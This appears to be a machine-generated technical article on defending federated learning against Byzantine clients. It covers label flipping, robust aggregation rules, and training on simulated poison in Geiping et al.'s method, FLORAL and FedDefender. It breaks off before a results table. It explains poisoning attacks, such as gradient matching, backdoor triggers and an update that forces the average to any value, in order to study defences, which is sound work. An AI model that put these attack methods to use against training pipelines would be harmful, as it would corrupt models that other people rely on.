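# Adversarial training with injected fake data as a defence against Byzantine clients in federated learning

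## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and the two kinds of defence

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many devices or organisations that keep their data to themselves. A central server sends out the current model, each participant (a client) improves it a little on its own data and sends back only the change, and the server combines the changes into a new shared model. The clients may be phones training a model to predict the next word a user types, or hospitals and banks that cannot pool their records. The main attraction is privacy. But because the server never receives the data, it cannot check them, so a client with faulty data, faulty software or bad intentions can make the model worse for everyone.

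Researchers defend against bad contributions in two broad ways. Some prepare in advance by making fake malicious data and training on it, hoping that real attacks will then do less harm. Others look for bad contributions as they arrive and discard them or give them less weight. How well either approach can work depends partly on how the server combines the contributions it receives.

### One round of federated averaging

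McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). At the start of a round the server holds the model's parameters $w_t$, a long list of numbers. It picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, splits them into small batches. For each batch it computes the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the model's error, and it takes a small step that way. It may pass over its data several times before it returns its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

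$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the participating clients hold. Client $k$'s update is the change it made to the model, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. In terms of these updates, the same rule is $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$, so the server moves the model by their weighted average.

The repeated local steps reduce communication, which is scarce when clients are phones on slow connections. McMahan and colleagues reported needing 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a single step per round. They mentioned clients that "send corrupted updates" as a practical problem but left it outside the scope of their work. FedAvg has no protection against such clients. The server even has to rely on each client to report its own weight $n_k$, since it cannot count examples it never sees.

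### What a Byzantine client can do

In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that may behave arbitrarily, and federated learning uses the word in the same sense. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, define an honest client as one that submits the update it computed, and a Byzantine client as one that submits an arbitrary value. A Byzantine client need not be malicious. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, list software bugs, network delays and biases in local datasets as causes, alongside deliberate attack. For their proofs, however, they assume the worst case, in which Byzantine clients know the server's aggregation rule, see the honest updates and work together.

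An attacker who controls a client can corrupt its update in two ways. The attacker can corrupt the client's data and then run the training honestly, or leave the data alone and change the update before sending it, for instance by reversing the sign of every number in it or adding random noise. An update computed from bad data still comes from ordinary training, so its size tends to be ordinary too, whereas an update altered after training can have any size and direction the attacker likes.

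The simplest way to corrupt data is label flipping, in which the client trains on real inputs with wrong labels. For a classifier of the handwritten digits 0 to 9, a random flip replaces every label with a digit drawn at random, so about one label in ten stays correct by chance. A cyclic flip moves every label up by one, so that 3 becomes 4 and 9 becomes 0. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) uses this version. Kritharakis and colleagues use a mirror flip, which turns each label $y$ into $9-y$. A source-to-target flip changes only one class, for example by relabelling every 7 as a 1. This kind is easy to miss in the overall accuracy, because if the shared model misread every 7 and nothing else, its accuracy on a balanced test set would fall by only ten points.

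In GAN poisoning, a client trains on mislabelled or misleading inputs made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), a system that learns to produce artificial examples resembling real ones.

### Why a plain average is so easy to capture

For example, ten clients with equal weight might each send a value for one coordinate of the update, which corresponds to one model parameter. Eight honest clients send +1 and two Byzantine clients send −1. The average is 0.6, so the model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If the Byzantine clients send −10 instead, the sum is 8 − 20 = −12 and the average is −1.2, so the model moves backwards although four in five clients are honest. The median is +1 in both cases.

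Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the preprint of the same work, showed that a single client is enough. Suppose that the server combines updates $V_1,\dots,V_n$ with any fixed non-zero weights, as $F = \sum_i \lambda_i V_i$. FedAvg is one such rule. An attacker who controls client $n$ and wants the result to be some vector $U$ sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

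The honest terms cancel, so $F = U$. If nine honest clients send +1 and one attacker wants the average to be −5, the attacker sends −59.

Training honest clients on fake malicious data, or in any other way, changes only the honest $V_i$, which the attacker subtracts. Preparing the honest clients therefore cannot by itself be enough against a client that may send anything. The server has to use an aggregation rule other than averaging.

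To hit $U$ exactly, however, the attacker must know the other updates and be able to send an update of any size (a huge vector will wreck the model even without that knowledge). A client that merely trains on flipped labels uses neither the other updates nor unlimited size, so the proof leaves open whether preparation helps against poisoned data.

### Rules that limit the damage

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme updates cannot move far. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two of the simplest such rules. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across clients. The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, drops a fraction $\beta$ from each end, and averages the rest. The fraction $\beta$ must be at least the fraction of Byzantine clients. In the example above, trimming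 20% from each end removes the two dirty values along with two honest ones and gives +1.

Norm bounding limits the length of each update. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), the server divides every update $\Delta_k$ by $\max(1, \lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M)$, which shrinks any update longer than $M$ to length $M$ and leaves shorter ones unchanged. With $M=1$ in the one-coordinate example, −10 becomes −1 and the average returns to 0.6. Clipping removes the attacker's advantage in size, but the two corrupted updates still count toward the average.

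Krum, the rule Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. The server chooses a number $f$ of Byzantine clients to tolerate. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then uses only the update with the lowest score. With ten clients and $f=2$, each update has six neighbours. An honest +1 scores 0. A dirty −10 scores 605, because its nearest neighbours are the other −10 and five honest updates, each at a squared distance of 121.

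The restriction to near neighbours matters because a rule that picked the update closest to all the others would fail against two colluding clients. One could send a vector so remote that it drags the centre of the whole group away, and the other could place its update at the new centre, where the rule would select it.

Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so it discards fewer honest updates than Krum. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a version that reruns Krum $m$ times, but did not prove the faster version, which scores the updates once and keeps the best $m$. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave what they describe as the first proof for the faster version, although practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum.

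Yin and colleagues also tested the median and the trimmed mean against label flipping. They divided the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at random among the machines. On a few machines they reversed the labels, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on.

| Model and attack | Mean, no attack | Mean, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
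| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 machines flipped | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network, 1 of 10 machines flipped | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

Under plain averaging, flipped labels on one machine in ten lowered the neural network's accuracy by 17 points, without any oversized updates. The trimmed mean recovered most of the loss. The median left the network almost seven points below its clean accuracy, so robust aggregation did not fully undo the attack even on an easy task with evenly divided data. In a separate test, one machine in ten had random labels, and each machine trained to completion before the server combined the models once. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 83.7% under the mean, and the median brought it back to 89.0%.

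### Why honest updates can look suspicious

All these rules assume that honest updates resemble one another. Blanchard and colleagues assume specifically that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution. This is reasonable when a company shuffles its own data across its own machines, but it is a poor description of data on phones or in hospitals. McMahan and colleagues made non-IID data, meaning client datasets that differ in distribution, a defining feature of the federated setting, and allowed that one client's error function might be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the error over everyone's data.

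Suppose a parameter matters only for recognising the digit 7, and only three of ten clients have any 7s. Those three send +1 for this parameter and the other seven send 0. The average is 0.3, so the model slowly learns to recognise 7s. The median is 0, and Krum, set to withstand two Byzantine clients, also selects a 0. Both robust rules discard the updates from the only clients with 7s, even though none of the clients is an attacker.

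The theory has the same problem built into it. Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule $F$ by its robustness coefficient:

$$\kappa^\star(F) = \sup \frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}$$

$S$ is the set of $n-f$ honest clients and $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of their updates. The numerator is the squared error of the server's result, the denominator is the spread of the honest updates, and the supremum takes the worst case over all updates and all choices of $S$. No rule can score below $f/(n-2f)$, and none has a finite score unless most clients are honest. With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, this lower bound is one third. Bareilles and colleagues derive bounds that put Krum's score between 1 and about 7.8, and Multi-Krum's with $m=8$ between about 1.3 and 4.4.

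These numbers are multiples of the spread among honest clients. A guarantee of 4.4 is strong when those clients nearly agree but offers little protection when they differ widely, because a wider spread lets an attacker deviate further without standing out. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, that non-IID data help poisoners and weaken robust aggregation.

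García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* that robust rules such as Krum often perform worse than plain FedAvg, especially when the model has many parameters. They attribute this partly to the use of a single distance over the whole update, which gives most weight to the layers with the most parameters, whether or not those layers matter most to the model's performance.

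### Three meanings of "adversarial"

"Adversarial training" usually refers to a defence against evasion. In evasion, an attacker alters an input to a trained model at test time, perhaps by changing a few pixels, so that the model gets it wrong. The defence adds such altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training set.

Training on simulated poisoning defends against attacks on the training process itself. The defender creates fake malicious data or updates and trains a model, or the server's defence, to withstand or recognise them. This is what adversarial training "with injected fake data" means as a defence against Byzantine clients. A model hardened against altered pixels does not necessarily cope with flipped labels.

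The "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" refers to a contest between two neural networks and doesn't imply an attacker. A generator produces fake examples, a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. An attacker can use a trained generator to produce poisoned training data, and a defender can use one to simulate such data.

### Prepare for poison, or find it and remove it

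Filters can miss poisoned data, which produce updates of ordinary size, and can flag honest clients whose unusual data make their updates look odd. A server that filters updates will therefore sometimes expel an honest client and lose data that no other client has. Preparation avoids this problem if training on simulated poison makes the model less sensitive to bad labels, because the server can then keep every client and need not guess how many are malicious. However, Blanchard and colleagues showed that a single client able to send any update can move an average to any value. The defender also has to choose the simulated poison in advance, and the real attacker may use something else.

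One kind of defence tries to find poisoned updates and keep them out of the average, so that they do no harm. In the scheme of Kritharakis and colleagues, for example, the server keeps a small trusted dataset, tests every client's model on it, splits the errors into a low group and a high group, and averages only the models in the low group. The server does not need to know the number of attackers, and the scheme is meant to work even when they outnumber the honest clients. But it assumes that honest clients hold data much like the trusted set, so it could exclude an honest hospital with unusual patients. An adaptive attacker, who knows the test, can also look for an update that passes it and still does damage. Newer detectors use other signals, such as how a client's updates change from round to round.

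The disagreement is about whether it is easier to predict what poison will look like or to recognise it among honest but varied updates once it arrives. The answer may well differ between flipped labels and updates that an attacker crafts directly. The two defences can also be combined. Honest clients can train on simulated poison while the server clips every update, or the server can use simulated attacks to train its detector.

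## The case for training a model on simulated poison

Training on simulated poison is most likely to work against clients that train on bad data but do not tamper with their updates. The strongest evidence for it comes from centralised training, where one party holds all the data, some of it poisoned. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, proposed creating poison during training and injecting it into the training batches to make the network insensitive to real poison.

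Clean-label poison is hard to spot because the attacker changes some training images very slightly and leaves their correct labels alone. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images. It also cites work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, by buying expired domains that the collection pointed to. If neither people nor filters can reliably pick out the poison, a training method that works without finding it is attractive.

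### The attacker's problem

Suppose an attacker wants one particular photograph of a bird to be classified as a dog. The attacker alters a few hundred dog photographs in the training set and leaves them labelled "dog". A model trained on the whole set then misreads that bird and behaves normally on everything else. Written as an optimisation problem, the attack is

$$\min_{\delta\in C}\ \mathcal{L}\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\,\theta(\delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(x_i+\delta_i, y_i;\,\theta)$$

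Here $x_t$ is the bird photograph (the target), $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the label "dog", $\delta_i$ is the change to training image $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The set $C$ limits the attacker to a small share of the images and to a maximum change per pixel, called the perturbation bound. A typical bound is 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The problem is called bilevel because one optimisation is nested inside another. The attacker chooses $\delta$, but its effect depends on the model the victim then trains on the altered data.

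Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model for every candidate $\delta$. Gradient matching, the strongest attack in this section when the victim trains a network from scratch, approximates the solution instead. Let $g$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss, so that moving the parameters against $g$ makes the model more likely to classify the bird as a dog. Let $p$ be the average training gradient on the altered dog photographs, which keep their correct labels. When the victim takes a training step of size $\eta$ against $p$, the attacker's loss changes by roughly $-\eta\, g\cdot p$. The attacker therefore adjusts the photographs until $p$ points in nearly the same direction as $g$. Every step the victim then takes against $p$ also makes the model more likely to classify the bird as a dog.

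### How the defender uses the attack

Evasion adversarial training solves a min-max problem, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{\delta} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)]$. The inner step finds the most damaging change to an input, and the outer step trains the model to get that input right anyway. Geiping and colleagues keep this structure but put a poisoning attack in the inner step. In simplified notation, the defender splits a batch of training data into images to poison, $x_P$, and stand-in targets, $x_T$, and solves

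$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x_P+\delta^\star, y_P;\theta)+\mathcal{L}(x_T,y_T;\theta)\big],\qquad \delta^\star\in\arg\min_{\delta\in C} A(\delta;\,x_P,x_T,\tilde y_T,\theta)$$

The function $A$ is the objective of some poisoning attack. It is small when the poison would push the stand-in targets towards the wrong labels $\tilde y_T$.

In this formula, $A$ can be any published attack that takes images, targets and wrong labels and returns altered images, so the defender can reuse attackers' code and swap in a stronger attack when one appears. The defender also has an easier job than a real attacker, who has to guess how the victim's training will go. The defender knows the current parameters $\theta$ and only needs poison that works against those.

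Each training step then goes as follows.

1. The defender takes a batch and assigns each image to the poison group with probability $s$. With a batch of 128 and $s=0.75$, about 96 images go into the poison group.
2. The remaining 32 or so images serve as stand-ins for the real target, which the defender does not know. The defender draws a wrong label for each of them.
3. The defender runs the chosen attack for a few steps ($n=5$), altering the images in the poison group within the perturbation bound so that they would push the stand-ins towards their wrong labels.
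4. The defender puts the batch back together and trains on it in the usual way, with the original labels throughout. The wrong labels from step 2 serve only to make the poison.

The last step resembles a clean-label attack, because it trains the model on altered images with their original labels. A real attacker, however, keeps one target throughout training, so every poisoned image pushes the model in the same direction. The defender's poison targets different images in every batch, and the model trains on those target images with their correct labels in the same step. The easiest way for the model to fit both the poison and the targets is to rely on features that small alterations can't shift much.

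Two common forms of data augmentation are nearly special cases of the routine above. Mixup blends pairs of training images, and cutout blanks out a random patch of an image. A crude poisoner might also blend a faint copy of the target into a training image, or paste a patch onto it, without any optimisation. Using one of these attacks in step 3 gives something very close to mixup or cutout, though the match with mixup is loose because standard mixup also blends the labels. The method is therefore a form of data augmentation in which an attack algorithm chooses the alterations.

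### Results on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues tested the defence mainly on CIFAR-10, whose training set contains 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. In the standard test, the attacker may alter 1% of them, or 500 photographs.

| Attack | How it works | Success, no defence | Success after training on simulated poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, from scratch | Aligns the gradients of the poison with that of the mislabelled target | 90% | 0% |
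| MetaPoison | Tunes the poison against several partly trained models | 69.5% | 10% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Plants a response to a secret patch that appears only at test time | 55.6% | 24.8% |
| Convex polytope | Surrounds the target with poison inside the network's feature space | 90% | 40% |

The first row gives the headline result, a fall from 18 successes (90%) to none in 20 fixed trials. The standard error on the 90% is about 6.7 points, so the fall cannot be luck. But the true success rate may not be zero, since a rate as high as 14% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports the same kind of test with 20 poisoned datasets, and attaches an error of 5.59 points to any result of exactly 0%. The MetaPoison figures are less precise still because they come from only ten targets.

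The results in the other rows are less impressive. A quarter of the images carrying the secret patch still fooled the hardened model, and the convex polytope attack still worked 40% of the time. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the poisoner could change each pixel by up to 16 levels in some attacks and up to 8 in others.

### Whether one strong attack is enough

A defender cannot train against every attack, especially those not yet invented. Geiping and colleagues claim that training against one strong attack also protects against others.

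In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) argue that the main targeted attacks all work by aligning the gradients of the poison with those of the target. Gradient matching does this directly. The bullseye polytope attack, a refinement of convex polytope that puts the target near the centre of the surrounding poison, makes the internal representations of poison and target similar, which also aligns their gradients. If training on simulated poison makes a model hard to mislead through aligned gradients, the model should be harder to mislead by any of these attacks.

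Yang and colleagues also tested the defence, with $s=0.5$, against bullseye polytope on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and more varied pictures than CIFAR-10. Over ten poisoned datasets, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against an undefended model and never against the defended one. The main evidence against the defence is that convex polytope, a closely related attack, still succeeded 40% of the time against the defended model on CIFAR-10.

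All of these attacks also share many features that the defender assumes. They change images slightly, keep the labels correct, and target a chosen image or trigger. Protection that carries over from one of them to another is weak evidence that the defence would work against a different kind of attack.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence of this kind should withstand adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of evasion defences, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who exploits that knowledge and is limited only by the agreed threat model. Here the attacker would know the routine, the simulated attack and the value of $s$. An obvious approach would be to train their own hardened model and craft poison against it.

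Geiping and colleagues tried adaptive attacks and reported that the defence withstood them. The routine's randomness helps because the attacker has to finalise the poison before training starts, without knowing which images will be in which batch, which will become stand-in targets or what the defender will add to them.

One of the adaptive attacks failed, however, because of what the researchers call gradient masking, which makes its failure weak evidence that the defence works. Attack algorithms find good poison by following gradients. If a defence makes those gradients uninformative, the search fails, but effective poison may well exist and another search method might find it. The history of evasion defences gives reason for caution. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried adaptive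 attacks on them. Similarly, the consensus was that poison that lowers a model's general accuracy could hardly harm evasion adversarial training, until *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack that does.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a comparable attack that defeats training on simulated poison. This is mildly reassuring, but few groups seem to have tried to find one.

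How well the defence works against larger amounts of poison is less clear. Geiping and colleagues tested it with up to 10% of the training data poisoned. Liu and colleagues nonetheless list it among the methods that become ineffective when many images are poisoned, although their own comparison uses a share of 1%. Larger shares matter more in federated learning, because if one client in ten is malicious and clients hold equal amounts of data, the attacker already controls 10% of the training set.

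### What changes inside the network

A network's feature space is the space of its internal activations, where images that it treats as similar lie close together. Geiping and colleagues compared this space in undefended and hardened networks. In the undefended network, a successful attack moves the target image away from its own class and places it among images of the poisoned class. In the hardened network, the target stays with its own class even though the training data contains the same poison.

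This fits the idea that the network has learned to resist poison. But the routine may instead be spoiling the attacker's alterations, which would make the defence narrower than it looks. The defender cannot tell real poison from clean images, so real poison is as likely as any other image to go into the poison group, where the defender alters it again.

Real poison is fragile enough for this to matter. Yang and colleagues looked for the smallest subset of poisoned images that made an attack work. In networks trained from scratch, only about 8% of the gradient-matching poison was effective, because few images can be changed enough within the perturbation bound. Liu and colleagues found that a network's output varies sharply around poisoned images, so a small further change can ruin the match between poison and target.

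They then tested random noise without a simulated attack. Noise of up to 32 brightness levels cut the success rate of gradient matching from 75% to between 0% and 5%, depending on the type of noise. According to Liu and colleagues, Geiping and colleagues had found that small random noise does not stop poisoning, so the amount evidently matters. The result shows that a defence can succeed against this attack without teaching the model anything about poison, though it doesn't prove that simulated poison works in the same way as noise.

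A second layer of alterations can disrupt a carefully tuned pattern of pixels, but it doesn't change a flipped label. A picture of a 7 labelled "1" is still labelled "1" after any amount of noise. If disruption accounts for most of the benefit on CIFAR-10, little of that benefit will carry over to clients with wrong labels.

### Later tests of the method

The most useful outside tests come from Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, who wrote both of the 2022 papers above. They were proposing rival defences, so they had no reason to overstate how well this one works. They varied $s$, which sets the strength of the defence. All the tests used gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned.

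| Test | No defence | $s=0.25$ | $s=0.5$ | $s=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: bound 8, 40 epochs, 100 datasets | 25% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Yang and colleagues: bound 16, 40 epochs, 20 datasets | 90% | 35% | 10% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues: bound 16, 80 epochs, 20 datasets | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0% |

An epoch is one pass over the training data. At $s=0.75$ the main result holds in every row, and the hundred datasets in the first row provide much stronger evidence for it than 20 trials could. At the weaker settings the attacker still sometimes succeeds, particularly with the larger bound. A defender who wants full protection therefore has to poison most of every batch, which reduces accuracy and takes more computing time.

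Training length remains a concern. Yang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded against 25% of undefended models after 40 epochs and 45% after 200, the standard length for their benchmark. They warn that a defence that works over 40 epochs may not work over 200. They did not test training on simulated poison for 200 epochs because it was too slow. The 80-epoch test by Liu and colleagues partly addresses this concern.

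Recent work has added little direct evidence. Han and colleagues (2026) still use gradient matching as one of their seven test attacks, so the threat remains current, but their defence is a filter that compares training images with a few examples verified by experts. A survey from the same year, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against clean-label attacks, because poisoned examples look statistically normal and escape anomaly detectors. That is a reason to distrust detectors, but it is hard to apply to training on simulated poison, which does not need to detect anything.

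### Bounds, targets and flipped labels

The defender has to choose a perturbation bound before training, and the simulated poison stays within it. This is reasonable for clean-label attacks, since poison that exceeds the bound by much is easier to see. The bound is harder to justify in federated learning, because only the client sees its images, so a malicious client has no need to keep its alterations subtle.

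Geiping and colleagues also did not test the simplest attack, random label flipping, which lowers overall accuracy. They tested targeted attacks and backdoors, which try to change the model's behaviour on a chosen image or trigger while leaving overall accuracy intact. A bound on pixel changes does not cover label flipping, because label flipping leaves the pixels unchanged.

The defender can still simulate flipped labels instead of altered images. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, did this for support vector machines (SVMs), an older type of classifier. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, an SVM classifies a new input $x$ as

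$$f(x)=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j\, y_j\, k(x,x_j)+b\Big)$$

where $k$ measures the similarity between $x$ and training example $x_j$, $b$ is a constant, and $\lambda_j$ is the weight of that example in the decision. The weights show directly which labels an attacker would most like to flip. In each round, the method of Bal and colleagues, called FLORAL, lists the examples with the largest weights, flips the labels of a random few of them, and takes one training step on the result. It then repeats the process with the new weights. The model gradually learns not to depend too heavily on any single label. When the data are already poisoned, the method also undoes some of the damage, since flipping a wrong label in a two-class problem makes it right. Bal and colleagues estimate that it corrects 25 to 35% of the poisoned labels in this way.

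The tests of FLORAL used a small artificial dataset of points in two classes and IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. On the artificial data with a quarter of the labels flipped, FLORAL finished at 76.8% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary SVM and 64.7% for a plain neural network. On IMDB with 40% of the labels flipped, it reached 86.4%, compared with 77.2% for RoBERTa, a language model trained in the usual way on the same labels.

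Little of FLORAL's large gain over RoBERTa on IMDB comes from simulated poison. FLORAL trains an SVM on features extracted from RoBERTa, and an ordinary SVM on the same features reached 85.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from switching to an SVM, and training on flipped labels added about half a point. With 10% of the labels flipped, the two SVMs tied at 90.4%. The five-point gain on the artificial data is better evidence that the idea can work, though that problem is far easier than recognising photographs. In both tests the attacker chose which labels to flip, so neither shows how well the method works against random flips.

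In all of these experiments, the defender also controls every step of training. The routine runs over the whole dataset, so it alters or relabels the attacker's examples too. In federated learning, a malicious client trains on its own poison, on its own machine, and has no reason to run the routine. The defender can rely only on honest clients to run it, and any protection this gives must persist after their updates are averaged with those from clients that did not.

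## Honest clients that train on simulated poison

Malicious clients will not train on simulated poison, so the honest clients need to find parameters that still work reasonably well after the server averages their updates with poisoned ones. Park, Han and colleagues (2023) tried this in *FedDefender* against label flipping and other attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy.

### What a dirty average does to the loss

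Let $w$ be the model that the server would get by averaging the honest clients alone, and let $v$ be the shift that the dirty updates add. If a share $b$ of equally weighted clients is malicious, $v$ equals $b$ times the difference between the average dirty update and the average honest one. With two malicious clients in ten, the model moves a fifth of the way from the honest average to the dirty one. A second-order expansion estimates how this shift changes $\mathcal{L}$, the average loss on the honest clients' data:

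$$\mathcal{L}(w+v)\approx \mathcal{L}(w)+g\cdot v+\tfrac{1}{2}\,v^\top H v$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $w$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Late in training $g$ is close to zero, so the damage is roughly $\tfrac12 v^\top Hv$. Honest clients can influence $H$, even though they can't stop attackers from sending dirty updates. A neural network usually has many parameter settings that fit the data about equally well, and the loss is flatter around some of them than around others.

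If the loss has curvature 2 in the direction of the shift and the shift has length 0.5, the loss rises by $\tfrac12\times2\times0.5^2=0.25$. With curvature 1, it would rise by only 0.125. But the damage grows with the square of the shift, so an attacker who can push 1.41 times as far cancels the benefit of the flatter parameters. Flatter parameters can help against dirty updates of ordinary size, such as those from flipped labels, but the server still needs a rule that limits how far any client can push. The expansion is also reliable only for small shifts.

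### A trial step on wrong labels

In FedDefender, each honest client slightly poisons its own model, measures the damage, and corrects for it. The client starts with an ordinary batch of correctly labelled images. For each image, it finds the ten images that its network represents most similarly and assigns the image the label of one of them, chosen at random. Most of the ten belong to the same class as the image, so only about 5 to 20% of the new labels are wrong.

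Park and colleagues keep the noise mild because too many wrong labels would distort the model. The amount also happens to match the threat. If every client took a single step on a batch of the same size, averaging eight honest updates with two from label-flipping clients would equal one step on pooled data with a fifth of the labels flipped. But the simulation is weakest for clients with very uneven data. If a client holds only 7s, all the borrowed labels are also 7, so the client simulates no poison.

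With step size $\eta$, the client first takes a trial step on the borrowed labels:

$$\tilde w = w-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}(w)$$

It then computes the loss on the correct labels at the damaged parameters $\tilde w$, but applies the resulting gradient to the original parameters $w$:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\tilde w)$$

The client discards $\tilde w$, so the wrong labels never directly change its model. Park and colleagues call this procedure a meta update, a term from research on training models to perform well after further training.

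For example, logistic regression with one weight $w$ gives an input $x$ the label 1 with probability $\sigma(wx)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let $w=1$ and $x=1$, with correct label $y=1$ and step size 1. The model then gives the correct label a probability of 0.731.

- An ordinary step uses the gradient $0.731-1=-0.269$ and moves the weight to 1.269.
- A trial step on the wrong label, 0, uses the gradient 0.731 and moves the weight to 0.269.
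- At 0.269 the model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.567, so the clean gradient is $-0.433$. Applied to the original weight, it gives 1.433.

Now suppose a real attacker forces one step on the wrong label. This step lowers the weight from 1.433 to 0.626 if the client made the corrected update, and from 1.269 to 0.488 if it made the ordinary one. The model then gives the correct label a probability of 0.65 with the correction and 0.62 without it, so the correction helps a little.

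With a single weight, however, the corrected update is just a longer step in the same direction, and an ordinary step of size 1.61 would have done the same. The two come apart only when there are many weights. To a first approximation,

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\tilde w)\approx g_{\text{clean}}-\eta H g_{\text{noisy}}$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{noisy}}$ are the gradients at $w$ on the correct and borrowed labels. The second term pushes back against the trial step, and it pushes hardest in directions where the clean loss curves most. A longer ordinary step would not do this.

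The evidence that the model ends up in a flatter region is experimental, and the formula doesn't guarantee it. When Park and colleagues shifted a shared model's parameters in random directions, its accuracy stayed higher and varied more smoothly if the clients had used the meta update. This test supports the idea only indirectly, because an attacker's shift is not random.

### Learning from a shared model that may be corrupted

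A second problem for clients with non-IID data is that each local model drifts towards its own client's data during training. A common remedy is knowledge distillation, which here would train the local model to imitate the outputs of the shared model that the server sent. But if dirty updates have already got past the server, the local model would also learn the attackers' errors.

FedDefender therefore has the client check the shared model against its own labels. For each image, it computes $\alpha$, the cosine similarity between the correct label $y$ and the shared model's prediction $F(x)$, and trains towards the blend

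$$\hat y=(1-\alpha)\,y+\alpha F(x)$$

The following example leaves out the method's adjustment to the confidence of $F(x)$. Suppose there are three classes, the image shows a dog, and the shared model gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and the other two classes 0.1 each. Then $\alpha$ is 0.98, and the client follows the shared model almost completely. If the shared model instead gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, $\alpha$ falls to 0.12 and the target for "dog" is still 0.89, so the shared model's confident error hardly affects the training. The check assumes that the client's own labels are right, so it would protect an honest client with careless labelling much less well.

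The method also limits where the shared model's knowledge enters the client's network. Later layers memorise wrong labels more readily than earlier ones, so the client attaches an auxiliary classifier partway up the network and trains it on the blended targets. In a second training step on the same batch, the client uses distillation to make the main and auxiliary classifiers agree, together with the ordinary loss on the correct labels.

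Park and colleagues knew which clients were malicious, so they could also compute the shared model that the honest clients alone would have produced. The local models' predictions had an average similarity of 0.64 to this clean model and 0.53 to the corrupted one. Under ordinary distillation, they were closer to the corrupted model (0.61) than to the clean one (0.55), so the safeguards evidently filter out some of the corruption.

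### Results under label flipping

The main experiments used ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, and 20 clients, four of them malicious. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked ten clients at random, and each trained for one pass over its data. On average, two of the ten were malicious, but all four would take part in about one round in 23. Park and colleagues gave the clients uneven mixtures of classes in every dataset except FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. The accuracies below are averages over the last five rounds.

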